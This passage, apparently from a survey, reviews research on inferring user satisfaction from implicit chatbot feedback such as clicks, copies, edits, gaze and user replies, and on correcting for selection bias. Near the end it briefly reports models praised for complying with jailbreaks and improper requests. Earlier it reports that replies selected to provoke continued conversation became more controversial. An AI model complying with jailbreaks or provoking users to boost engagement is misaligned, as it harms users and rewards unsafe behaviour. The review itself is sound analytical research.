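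To test whether students chose the first result simply because it was better, Joachims and colleagues ran a second experiment with 22 students. They secretly swapped the top two results for some students, reversed the whole page for others, and left the order unchanged for the rest. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked. In the normal and swapped conditions, when the judges thought the first result was better, students who clicked only one of the top two chose the first in 34 of 36 cases. When the judges thought the second was better, these students still chose the first in 15 of 24 cases. The counts are small, but the gap between the two rates is too large to put down to chance. The researchers attribute this bias toward the first position to trust in Google's ranking.

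The quality of the whole page also affected which results students clicked. When the order was reversed so that the worst results came first, students clicked results that the judges had ranked lower. A click shows that a result looked better than its neighbours, but on a bad page that result may still be poor.

The researchers therefore treated clicks as comparisons. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, they probably saw the second and fourth and passed over them, because people mostly read from the top down. This suggests that they preferred the third result to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between judges. Accuracy stayed at about 80% on swapped and reversed pages, because the rule counts a click only when the user has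 skipped something that Google placed higher. The eye-tracking data also supported the assumption about reading order, since students had looked at the second result 83% of the time before clicking the third.

Another rule, which prefers a clicked result to an unclicked one just below it, agreed with judges even more often, at 84.1%. But it would have scored 62.4% even if users had always clicked the first link without reading anything, because Google's order was usually right. On pages where that order was reversed, the rule's accuracy was only 70%. High agreement with judges can therefore come partly from the existing ranking, and a system trained on such data mostly learns to reproduce its own ranking.

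In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), Joachims, Granka and colleagues extended the method to people who search several times for the same thing, and found it reasonably accurate there too. But the method depends on users skipping some results in a list, which they can't do when an assistant gives a single answer.

### Weighing one kind of act against another

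Most products log many kinds of acts, and engineers often set the weight of each by hand. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) estimated the weights for Twitter notifications from data on millions of users. They needed to assume the meaning of one act, and chose the "See less often" button because they thought nobody would press it for a notification they value. They rejected the favourite button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

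Their model started from a 50% probability that a user valued a notification. A click raised that to 65%, watching the notification's video to 77% and a reply to 93%. Lingering for more than six seconds raised it to 80%, and for more than twelve seconds to 95%.

An earlier version of the model had put a click at 32%, as if clicking were a sign of dislike. The researchers traced this to people often opening a notification to see what it was before pressing "See less often". Once they adjusted the model for this, a click counted in the notification's favour. A simpler model, which treated the acts as independent of one another apart from their link to value, gave impossible negative probabilities for nearly all of them. It is therefore risky to count a copy, a long visit and a friendly reply as three independent signs that a user valued an answer.

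The percentages still depend on what Milli and colleagues assumed about the button and the order of events. They checked that the ranking of the actions was plausible, but did not compare it with what users said they valued.

### Copies

A log can record that a user copied something, and sometimes which part. Copying varies with the task, so *MemoryBench* (2025), a test of how well language-model systems learn from experience, has its simulated users copy long answers four times as often as they press "like", and never copy short ones. This rule is a modelling assumption, but it makes sense, since someone who asks for a boiling point can read the number without needing to copy it.

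People sometimes copy text for reasons other than approval, such as to check a claim in a search engine or ask a colleague whether it is right. Similarly, coding assistants log when a developer accepts a suggestion, but the developer may delete it a minute later.

A developer can learn more from a partial copy. If the user copies a recipe's ingredients but not its cooking method, the method resembles a search result that the user skipped. But the user may already know how to roast vegetables, in which case they didn't need the method, even if it was good.

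### Staying, leaving and the length of the next message

In small talk there is little to copy, and the simplest signal is whether the user keeps talking. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several signals of this kind. It used the public logs of BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot for open-ended conversation, which contained 3.1 million messages each from the bot and its users between August 2022 and January 2023.

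For each signal, the researchers labelled a bot message good or bad according to what the user did next. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to that point. For each reply, the chatbot produced 20 candidate messages and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. The chatbot received no further training, so the experiment shows the effect of selecting messages for a signal. Five crowdworkers compared each selected message with one from the original chatbot, and the majority decided which was better. GPT-3.5 then labelled 200 messages per signal for undesirable qualities.

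| A bot message counted as good if the user's next message | Lead over the original (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Existed at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Had at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Had at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Was positive or neutral, with at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Was positive, with at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
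| Expressed joy, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the share of comparisons that the new message won minus the share it lost. For example, with the 20-word signal, it won 43%, lost 31% and tied the rest. Only this signal and the joy signal had leads clearly larger than chance would produce.

Selecting for any reply brought no improvement and made controversial messages more common. Pang and colleagues suggest that such messages may provoke the user into replying again. In the choice model, an insult makes leaving less attractive without making the conversation better. The signal is the same whether a user stays to argue or out of interest.

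The 20-word signal had the largest lead with annotators, and its share of controversial messages was the same as the original chatbot's. Its share of unfriendly messages rose from 9% to 12.5%, but that is only seven more messages in 200 and could easily be chance. The drop in controversial messages under the joy signal, from 34 to 17, is more convincing. But Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger at an injustice, and the table doesn't show this.

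Part of the improvement did not come from users, since picking the candidate to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability gave a lead of 3 points. The 20-word signal beat that method by 7.5 points and the joy signal beat it by 4. The instructions also told the crowdworkers that a good message is sensible, engaging and friendly, which probably helped the signals that reward cheerful replies.

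The classifiers had trouble predicting what users would do. On data where guessing would be right half the time, they predicted a 20-word reply with 76% accuracy, but any reply with only 68%. Their accuracy in predicting the length of the conversation stayed below 60%, and the researchers dropped those signals. Many conversations end because the user has to go, which can't be predicted from the bot's messages.

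BlenderBot was a small model made for chatting, and long, happy replies are weaker evidence of a good answer when someone is using an assistant for work. A user who gets a correct answer about cooking times may never write back, while one who gets a wrong answer may write three paragraphs about the mistake, which would count as a success under the 20-word signal.

### Edits to a draft

Unlike most other signals, an edit supplies a second answer to compare with the first. If an assistant drafts an email and the user rewrites the opening before sending it, the log contains both versions, and the user presumably preferred the later one. Jeon and colleagues likewise interpret an improvement to a robot's movement as a comparison between the original and the improved version. The size of the edit also indicates how much work the draft left for the user.

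*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework in which the assistant's goal is to keep the user's total editing small. The size of an edit is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final text.

Their algorithm, CIPHER, changes the assistant's instructions and leaves the language model unchanged. For each new task, it looks up the most similar past tasks, along with its notes on what the user seemed to want in each, such as bullet points or an informal tone. A language model merges those notes into one description, which goes into the prompt for the new draft. If the user then makes more than minor edits, the language model compares the two versions and writes a new note on the preference that would best explain the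 changes. This approach avoids the expense of training a separate model for every user. Users can also read and correct the notes.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful stories for young children for news articles. On summaries, total editing fell from about 48,300 tokens without learning to 33,000 with the best version of CIPHER. On emails, it fell from 31,100 to 8,400, a cut of 73%. With an assistant that knew the preferences in advance, the totals were only 6,600 for summaries and 1,900 for emails, so CIPHER still had a good deal to learn, particularly about summaries.

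Two simpler methods inferred a single preference from past edits and applied it to every document. On summaries, both led to more editing than no learning at all, with about 57,900 tokens of edits for one and 65,200 for the other. An assistant using such a method might infer from one set of edits that its user likes bullet points, and then put them in documents where the user doesn't want them.

The simulated user is the weak point of the experiment. It edited only for style and was supposed to edit every draft that didn't match its preference. Real users also correct facts and add things the assistant could not have known. Someone who changes a recipe from two portions to four may have no complaint about the draft and just have learned that guests are coming. Other users leave a mediocre draft unedited because fixing it isn't worth the effort, or throw it away. PRELUDE would count an unedited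 draft as a complete success.

The tests with people were small. Seven of the researchers' acquaintances preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the strongest competing method in 11 of 15 pairs. Three other people edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers had assigned them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the assistant that knew the preferences. It is still unclear how well the method would work with people who edit for their own reasons.

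### Mouse movement and gaze

Even people who don't copy, edit or reply give off signals when they read. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about what reading time means. Joachims and colleagues recount that studies of news readers found that people spent longer on stories that interested them, but a study of web search found that reading time did not indicate relevance, since it varied with the person and the task. People may also linger over a paragraph because it is confusing.

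Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse and gaze data could predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Their 59 paid workers asked 1,336 questions about topics they had probably heard of but did not know well. For 695 of the questions, the website showed answers from two models side by side, and the worker chose the better one. From the mouse and gaze data, the researchers calculated measures including how far down each answer the worker read and how long the worker spent on it. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice.

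Models that saw only the text were right about 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, probably because the answers came from capable models and rarely contained obvious mistakes. Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%, compared with 63% without gaze and 61% without the mouse. Mouse data was most useful for long answers, where workers had to scroll and the pointer followed their eyes closely. Workers tended to read further into the answer they preferred.

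The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements by training a first forest on all of the data, including the examples they later tested on. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%, about five points better than text alone. Only 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks, and the tests set aside questions rather than workers. The training data therefore probably included the habits of most of the people whose choices the forest was predicting, so the result may not carry over to new people.

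Paid workers also read differently from ordinary users. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer before they could ask another question, so they had good reason to read both answers. The researchers excluded 24 workers, partly for writing weak summaries of their conversations. A product would have to work with data from people who skim, switch tabs or don't move the mouse.

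The study also covered single answers, the usual case in a product. For these, the mouse and gaze data explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings on a five-point scale, partly because workers used the scale differently and rarely changed their score within a session. When the researchers had the forest model predict whether the latest answer was better than the previous one, it was right 63% of the time, but on only 248 examples.

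Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini judged their answers on a ten-point scale. Training on the text-only predictions improved answers by 0.12 points on average, and training on predictions that used the mouse but not gaze improved them by 0.35. Adding gaze cut the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. Training on the workers' own stated choices improved answers by only 0.11, which is odd because the forest had learned to imitate those choices. The researchers attribute this to the forest's confidence scores, which their training method could use and which the stated choices lacked. If so, some of the benefit came from those scores and would not require mouse data. To check the judge, human raters compared answers to 30 prompts from one of the eight models. They preferred the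 answers after training, but the check covered the version with gaze and not the more successful one without it.

Even if the accuracy held up, the forest would be less practical than an ordinary reward model, which can score thousands of new answers that nobody has read. The forest needs a recording of someone reading each answer, so users have to read every new batch before the forest can score it.

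## Finding feedback in what users write back

A chatbot's log already contains every message its users write, so developers can study replies without webcams or mouse tracking. Replies also help show whether a user was satisfied with the chatbot's last message. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier judged this correctly about 75% of the time from the conversation up to that message, and about 95% of the time when it was also given the user's reply. But these users had to write feedback whenever the chatbot's message was bad, which made the task easier. For members of the public, who could write what they liked, adding the reply raised the classifier's score only from 65 to 71 out of 100, on a measure that penalizes both missed complaints and false alarms. Part of the difference between the groups may be because the classifier wasn't trained on the second one.

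### Two public collections of conversations

Most companies keep their users' conversations private, so researchers rely heavily on two public collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released one million conversations from the free website that also hosts Chatbot Arena. Between April and August 2023, visitors could talk to a single model or compare two side by side. The site offered 25 models, but about half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

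The other collection is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their anonymised conversations. The first version contains just over a million conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

LMSYS and WildChat users wanted different things. LMSYS users asked mostly about coding and software, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. WildChat users more often brought their own tasks. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, 62% opened with a request for help with writing or a similar task. WildChat users' messages averaged 296 tokens, compared with 70 on LMSYS.

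A visitor testing a model may write "that's wrong" just to see whether it backs down, so WildChat is probably the better guide to complaints from people who need an answer. But its users aren't typical either. They found a free service on a website for AI developers, and OpenAI's filter for harmful content flagged about 6% of their messages, twice the LMSYS rate. A later version of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025. Its newest data need care because *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period, a sign that some of the traffic was not ordinary use.

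### Five kinds of reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort naturally occurring feedback into five kinds. The table gives an example of each from the user who asked for a dinner in under 30 minutes and got a 45-minute traybake. The last column counts the cases the researchers found when they read a sample of LMSYS conversations.

| Kind of reply | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "A quick dinner, 30 minutes at most including prep" | 37 |
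| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted something that takes under 30 minutes" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Does that include chopping the vegetables?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

The researchers treat the first four as negative, but they differ in how negative and how useful they are. A correction shows the developer what to change. When a user rephrases a request, the model answers it again, which can supply the second answer that ordinary use lacks, and the later answer may be better. A request for clarification is a mild complaint, which suggests that the answer was broadly right but left something out.

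An earlier version of the scheme had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because nobody can recognise such a case from the user's reply alone without first checking the model's answer for mistakes.

### How often users write feedback

The researchers took the first 300 LMSYS conversations that had more than one user message and removed those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 that remained, 77 (35%) contained feedback. Only about a third of all LMSYS conversations have a second user message, so the rate for the whole collection would be closer to 12%.

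Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared this with conversations from the self-feeding chatbot of 2019, in which an earlier team found 11 cases in 100 conversations. The LMSYS sample had 41 cases per 100, excluding praise, which the earlier team did not count. The old chatbot made plenty of mistakes, so its lower count wasn't due to a lack of errors. The researchers think that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally. That is plausible, but the people in the 2019 data were crowdworkers making small talk, with no task that a bad answer could spoil. A comparison with one old dataset can't separate the effect of better models from that of different users.

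Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 74 LMSYS and 34 WildChat conversations, and found feedback in more than half of these messages. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of the 74 second messages and 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback. In the WildChat conversations, the counts were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

These rates are far above 35% partly because they count messages, not conversations. The LMSYS conversations were also ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so a high rate was certain. Users who are happy with the second answer have little reason to write a fifth message, so those messages come mostly from dissatisfied users. The definition of feedback is also broad: Liu and colleagues include "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", although the user may not have thought about labels before seeing the plot.

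Larger samples give much lower rates. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 replies from WildChat and found negative feedback in 17%, positive feedback in 1% and neither in about 82%. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 177,692 replies from American WildChat users writing in English. When the assistant had made a claim or recommendation that the user could check, 25% of replies questioned or disputed it. Those replies made up about 17% of all replies. The two studies count different things, so the match is partly luck, but one reply in six is a safer guess for WildChat as a whole than the nine in ten that Liu and colleagues found in 34 conversations.

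### Extracting feedback with a language model

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to find the feedback. The prompt described the five kinds of reply, with an example of each, and included the full conversation. For every piece of feedback, the model had to return a record in JSON, a format that programs can easily read. One field contained the kind of reply and the other a quote of the user's words. If the model found no feedback, it had to write "No Feedback" in the first field and leave the second empty.

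A script then discarded any record that lacked a field, named a kind of reply that didn't exist or quoted words that appeared in none of the user's messages. The last check catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that aren't feedback. Processing each conversation took about ten seconds, so one graphics card would need about 39 days for the 334,319 LMSYS conversations with a second user message.

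The categories were essential. When the researchers left them out and asked for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched the feedback that people had found. It often picked the user's original request, which was written before there was an answer to judge. Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave more than 96% of its findings the top score.

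Even with the best prompt, the model made many mistakes. On the conversations that people had labelled, it reported 134 cases, of which 58 were real. Its precision, the share of reported cases that are real, was 0.43. Its recall, the share of real cases that it found, was about 0.58. When the model also had to name the right kind of reply, precision fell to 0.28 and recall to 0.38.

The full run produced 173,859 examples. If the precision matched the test, about 75,000 of them are real and 99,000 are false alarms. If the recall did too, the conversations contain about 129,000 real cases, of which the model missed 54,000. Only about 49,000 examples would be both real and correctly sorted. The test was small, so the number of real examples could easily be 66,000 or 83,000. It could also be lower, because the researchers tested the method only on English conversations but ran it on every language.

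The model found feedback in 34.5% of the conversations in the full run, the same share that people found in their sample. This match is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because it could miss many real cases and still reach the same share by adding about as many false ones.

### How much people agree, and what a better prompt achieves

Some of the errors are cases on which people would disagree too. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is

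κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of messages on which two people agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that each of them marks 30% of messages as feedback, and that they agree on 85%. By chance they would both say yes to 9% of messages and no to 49%, so c is 0.58 and κ is 0.27 / 0.42, or 0.64.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' two annotators had an agreement score of 0.65 on whether a reply contained feedback. When both found feedback, they chose the same kind 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues' annotators scored 0.70 on the same yes-or-no question, 0.74 when sorting replies into positive, negative and neither, and 0.60 when using all the categories. Disagreement on this scale cannot explain a precision of 0.43, because in the invented example 75% of the messages that one person marks are also marked by the other.

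Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with worked examples and gave it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They compared it with the earlier prompt on full conversations, where the model had to label every user message after the first:

| Task | Accuracy, earlier prompt | Accuracy, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or none | 31% | 42% |
| Positive, negative or none | 30% | 55% |
| All five kinds or none | 22% | 49% |

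On the first task, the new prompt raised recall from 27% to 36% but lowered precision from 76% to 61%.

The new prompt is better overall, but the results are inconsistent. Merging "positive" and "negative" into one category cannot make a correct label wrong, so accuracy should be highest on the first task. The published error rates also imply that about two-thirds of the messages in the first test contained feedback, compared with about a quarter in the second. With either share, a program that gave every message the same label would have been more accurate than the new prompt. Marking every message as feedback would have been 67% accurate if two-thirds is right, and marking none would have been about 75% accurate if a quarter is right.

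The prompt did much better on short excerpts containing only a request, an answer and the user's reply, with 81% accuracy on the yes-or-no question and no false alarms. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from long conversations, which are also where most feedback occurs.

Biswas and Lin also report high precision for their extractor. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to label replies as accepting an answer, checking it ("Are you sure?"), challenging it, or doing none of these. A person then reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively.

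These figures are about twice the precision of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method, but the task was easier. The model had to label a given message but didn't have to quote the relevant words, and there was no separate category for rephrased requests. Only one person checked the labels. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure recall, so the model could have missed many complaints.

Less direct replies are still hard for models to recognise. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 language models on WildChat replies that conflicted with the earlier conversation without openly revising it. When the models answered the user, they handled the conflict correctly only 20% of the time on average. They did better when asked to classify the reply, but still often mistook it for normal dialogue.

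### Scoring a whole conversation

A developer can estimate how satisfied the user was with the conversation as a whole, instead of searching for particular messages. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) did this for Microsoft's assistant Bing Copilot in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*. Their method, SPUR, starts with conversations that users have rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. GPT-4 reads each conversation with its rating and lists up to three ways the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses the lists, one batch at a time, into two rubrics of ten items each. The satisfaction rubric includes thanks and follow-up questions, and the dissatisfaction rubric includes repetition and sudden endings.

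To score a new conversation, GPT-4 checks it for all 20 items. An item gets 0 if it is absent, and otherwise 1 to 10 according to how much it probably affected the user's satisfaction. The overall score is

R = (sum of satisfaction items) − (sum of dissatisfaction items).

If the dinner user has to repeat the request (−7 points) and later thanks the assistant for a stir-fry (+5 points), R is −2. A developer can see from the items why the score is low, but can't tell from the total that the traybake was the bad answer.

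After learning from about 400 rated conversations, SPUR predicted the ratings of other conversations with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 75.4 out of 100. GPT-4 without the rubrics scored 68.3. A simple linear model that used a numerical summary of the text scored 73.3, only about two points below SPUR, with much less computation. An open reward model scored 52.7. Microsoft attributes this low score to reward models learning from people other than the user in the conversation, though the comparison included only one such model.

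The rubrics don't transfer well between products. Lin and colleagues also tested SPUR on three collections of task-oriented conversations, such as those about booking a hotel or a table. Rubrics learned from each collection raised F1 by 9% to 21% over the Copilot rubrics. The booking rubric, for example, had an item for failed bookings.

SPUR also learns only from people who press the thumbs buttons, and it classifies every conversation as either satisfying or unsatisfying. When *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) added a neutral category to the same three collections, SPUR scored much lower. SPUR was not designed for that test, but in many real conversations it is unclear whether the user was satisfied. Researchers still use SPUR as a point of comparison, for example in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026).

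SPUR and the five-way scheme can also classify the same message in opposite ways. SPUR's rubric counts a follow-up question in the assistant's favour, because it suggests interest, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for clarification against the assistant. "Does that include chopping the vegetables?" could be either a follow-up question or a request for clarification. The choice determines whether a model trained on the message learns to repeat the answer or avoid it.

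### Errors that remain

The hardest replies to classify are often new requests. In one LMSYS conversation, a user asked the model how it worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for clarification, but the human annotator considered it a new question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call many such cases debatable, because the first answer might have covered the point.

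Repeated requests can be misleading too, because someone who pastes the same template with a new subject can look like someone rephrasing a request that failed. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, shows a cluster of WildChat conversations in which people generate prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that scripts may have sent to the LMSYS site.

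Feedback can also be about an earlier answer. Suppose the assistant suggests the traybake and then, when asked, writes a good shopping list. If the user replies "wait, 45 minutes is too long", the complaint is about the recipe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all feedback as being about the latest answer, so their method would count the shopping list as a failure.

Even a correctly identified complaint may be unfair. *WildReward* describes users who objected when a model had rightly refused a sensitive request. Such cases are probably a small share of complaints, because Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 3% of the answers they sampled, and refusals were about as common in answers followed by complaints as in other answers.

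Complaints also greatly outnumber praise. The examples that Mixtral extracted include about 15 negatives for every positive, compared with about 10 in the sample that people labelled. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it is less useful. Developers therefore get few examples of what a model should repeat. Thumbs ratings can fill part of this gap. In a week of Copilot traffic, Lin and colleagues found that users gave more of their praise through the buttons and more of their complaints in text.

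The ratio of positive to negative feedback depends heavily on what counts as positive. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, positive replies to ChatGPT were more than four times as frequent as negative ones. That figure comes from automated sentiment classifiers, which may count a cheerful next question as positive, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues count only direct praise or confirmation. ChatGPT in 2025 was also far better than the models of 2023, so its users probably had less to complain about.

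## Who gives feedback, who stays silent, and how to correct for it

Even a perfect method of finding feedback would cover only the users who gave some. Silent users may have liked the answer more or less than those users did, and we can't tell which by collecting more logs.

### Noise and selection bias

Random noise is the easier problem. Suppose that 80% of users like answer A and 60% like answer B, and that everyone votes, but one user in ten presses the wrong button. A then scores 74% and B scores 58%. The errors shrink the gap, but A is still ahead, and the developer becomes more confident of that as more votes come in.

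Selection bias arises when the users who react have different opinions from the users who don't. Suppose that 80% of users like A and 60% like B. Nobody presses the wrong button, but only 2% of users vote, except that 10% of those who dislike A vote because they find it so irritating. Out of 1,000 users, 16 vote for A and 20 against it, so it scores 44%. For B, the votes are 12 to 8, or 60%. B therefore looks better, and more votes would make the developer more confident of the wrong ranking.

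Thumbs ratings and unsolicited reactions share this problem because users choose whether to give them. The distortion may be large in real products. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with a raw score of 34% and a "recovered" true quality of 83%. But the 83% apparently comes from a correction method that Morandi helped design, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

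### Who reacts

Meta collected more direct evidence by paying people to judge chatbot messages that users had ignored. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied 227,000 public conversations with BlenderBot 3. About 31% of users pressed a thumbs button at least once, but 96% of the bot's messages got no reaction. The researchers sampled messages with each kind of reaction, including none. Three crowdworkers judged each sampled message, and the majority decided whether it was good.

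| User's reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

Silence was much closer to approval than to dislike. By the crowdworkers' standards, a developer who counted every ignored message as a failure would have been wrong more than four times out of five. Users may have had different standards, since crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users had called nonsensical.

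Hostile users reacted less often than others. In about a quarter of the conversations, a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers judged 77% of the bot's messages good in these conversations, compared with 86% in the rest. Yet users gave a thumbs-down to only 1.6% of its messages in the flagged conversations, compared with 2.4% in the rest. Judged by thumbs-downs alone, the bot would have seemed to do better with people who were trying to provoke it.

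Much less is known about how people who give feedback differ from other users. *Constraining Participation* surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. More than three-quarters were under 35, and 63% were men. But the researchers looked for people who had given feedback, partly on forums for software developers, and had no matching group of silent users, so the respondents may just resemble the people who used ChatGPT at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may press the thumbs buttons more often after very good or very bad answers. It still used the ratings to study changes over time because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others.

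Users' requests also affect what they praise. Liu and colleagues automatically scored the toxicity of 1,000 prompts followed by praise, 1,000 followed by complaints and 1,000 chosen at random from each of the LMSYS and WildChat collections. In both collections, the prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of these prompts and found users praising models that had complied with improper requests. Many of the LMSYS prompts followed by praise were jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

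Praised prompts had the lowest average quality on LMSYS but the highest on WildChat, where people more often bring real tasks. The program that identified praise made many mistakes, so the true difference in toxicity could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Correcting for selection bias would not stop training from rewarding harmful answers. A user who thanks a model for help with a scam did like the answer, so even a perfect estimate of users' preferences would reward it.

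### Splitting a copy into liking and propensity

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities and the social media company Xiaohongshu, developed a method called ImplicitRM to correct for silence. It assumes that a user copies an answer only when two things are true: the user likes it, and the user is disposed to act on that. If g is the probability that the user likes the answer and t is the propensity to copy, then

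P(copy) = g × t.

As in the earlier example of copying, suppose that users like 60% of the answers, this time both to factual questions and in open conversation. Those who like a factual answer copy it 80% of the time, but those who like an answer in open conversation copy it only 10% of the time. If disposition to copy doesn't depend on liking, every 100 answers of each kind divide into four groups:

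| User's opinion and disposition | Copies the answer? | Factual questions | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, disposed to copy | Yes | 48 | 6 |
| Likes it, not disposed to copy | No | 12 | 54 |
| Dislikes it, disposed to copy | No | 32 | 4 |
| Dislikes it, not disposed to copy | No | 8 | 36 |

The log shows copy rates of 48% and 6%, and it doesn't separate the three groups who copied nothing. Of the 52 uncopied factual answers, users liked 12, so the probability that a user liked an uncopied answer is 0.23. In open conversation it is 54 out of 94, or 0.57. The general formula is

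w = g(1 − t) / (1 − gt).

ImplicitRM has two small networks on top of a language model that stays fixed. One network is the reward model, which estimates g for each answer, and the other estimates t. In each round of training, the program uses their current estimates to calculate the probability that an answer belongs to each group. It then updates the reward model. A copied answer counts fully as liked, and an uncopied one counts as liked with weight w and disliked with weight 1 − w. The reward model's penalty for an uncopied answer is therefore

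−w log g − (1 − w) log(1 − g),

with w held constant during the update. The program updates the propensity network in the same way, using the probability that the user was disposed to copy, and then starts the next round with the new estimates.

### How the corrections compare

The simplest approach treats silence as dislike. In the example, it estimates users' approval at 48% for factual answers and 6% for open conversation. A policy trained on these scores might learn to respond to small talk with text that people would paste into their notes.

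Inverse propensity weighting divides each copy by the probability that a satisfied user would copy that kind of answer. A copied factual answer counts as 1.25 copies and a copied answer in open conversation counts as 10, so the estimated satisfaction rate is correctly 60% for both. But the developer has to know these probabilities, and large weights make the estimates unstable. With 100 answers of each kind, chance typically moves the estimate by about 6 percentage points for factual questions and 24 for open conversation.

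Positive-unlabelled learning treats copied answers as liked and uncopied answers as a mixture of liked and not liked. Wang and colleagues point out that such methods usually assume every uncopied answer is equally likely to have been liked. If the log contains equal numbers of factual and open-conversation answers, that probability is 45% (66 of 146 uncopied answers). Applying this correct average to every uncopied answer puts the share of liked answers at 72% for factual answers and 48% for open conversation. These estimates are closer to the truth but still favour the kind of answer that people copy.

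If ImplicitRM has the right group probabilities, it adds 23% of the 52 uncopied factual answers to the 48 copied ones, for a total of 60. It also gets 60 for conversational answers, by adding 57% of the 94 uncopied ones to the 6 copied ones.

Wang and colleagues tested these approaches on three public datasets with simulated copies. R² is the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

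| Method | Factual / open (example) | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as dislike | 48% / 6% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 60% / 60% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | 72% / 48% | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 60% / 60% | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The table's positive-unlabelled learning results come from one common version of the method. The best competing method on each dataset scored 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. Most of the improvement over the simplest approach therefore comes from recognising that users may like answers they don't copy, and ImplicitRM adds a smaller gain. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, another method had a lower average error than ImplicitRM. Inverse propensity weighting did much worse in the experiment than in the example because it had to estimate the propensities and still counted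 uncopied answers as disliked.

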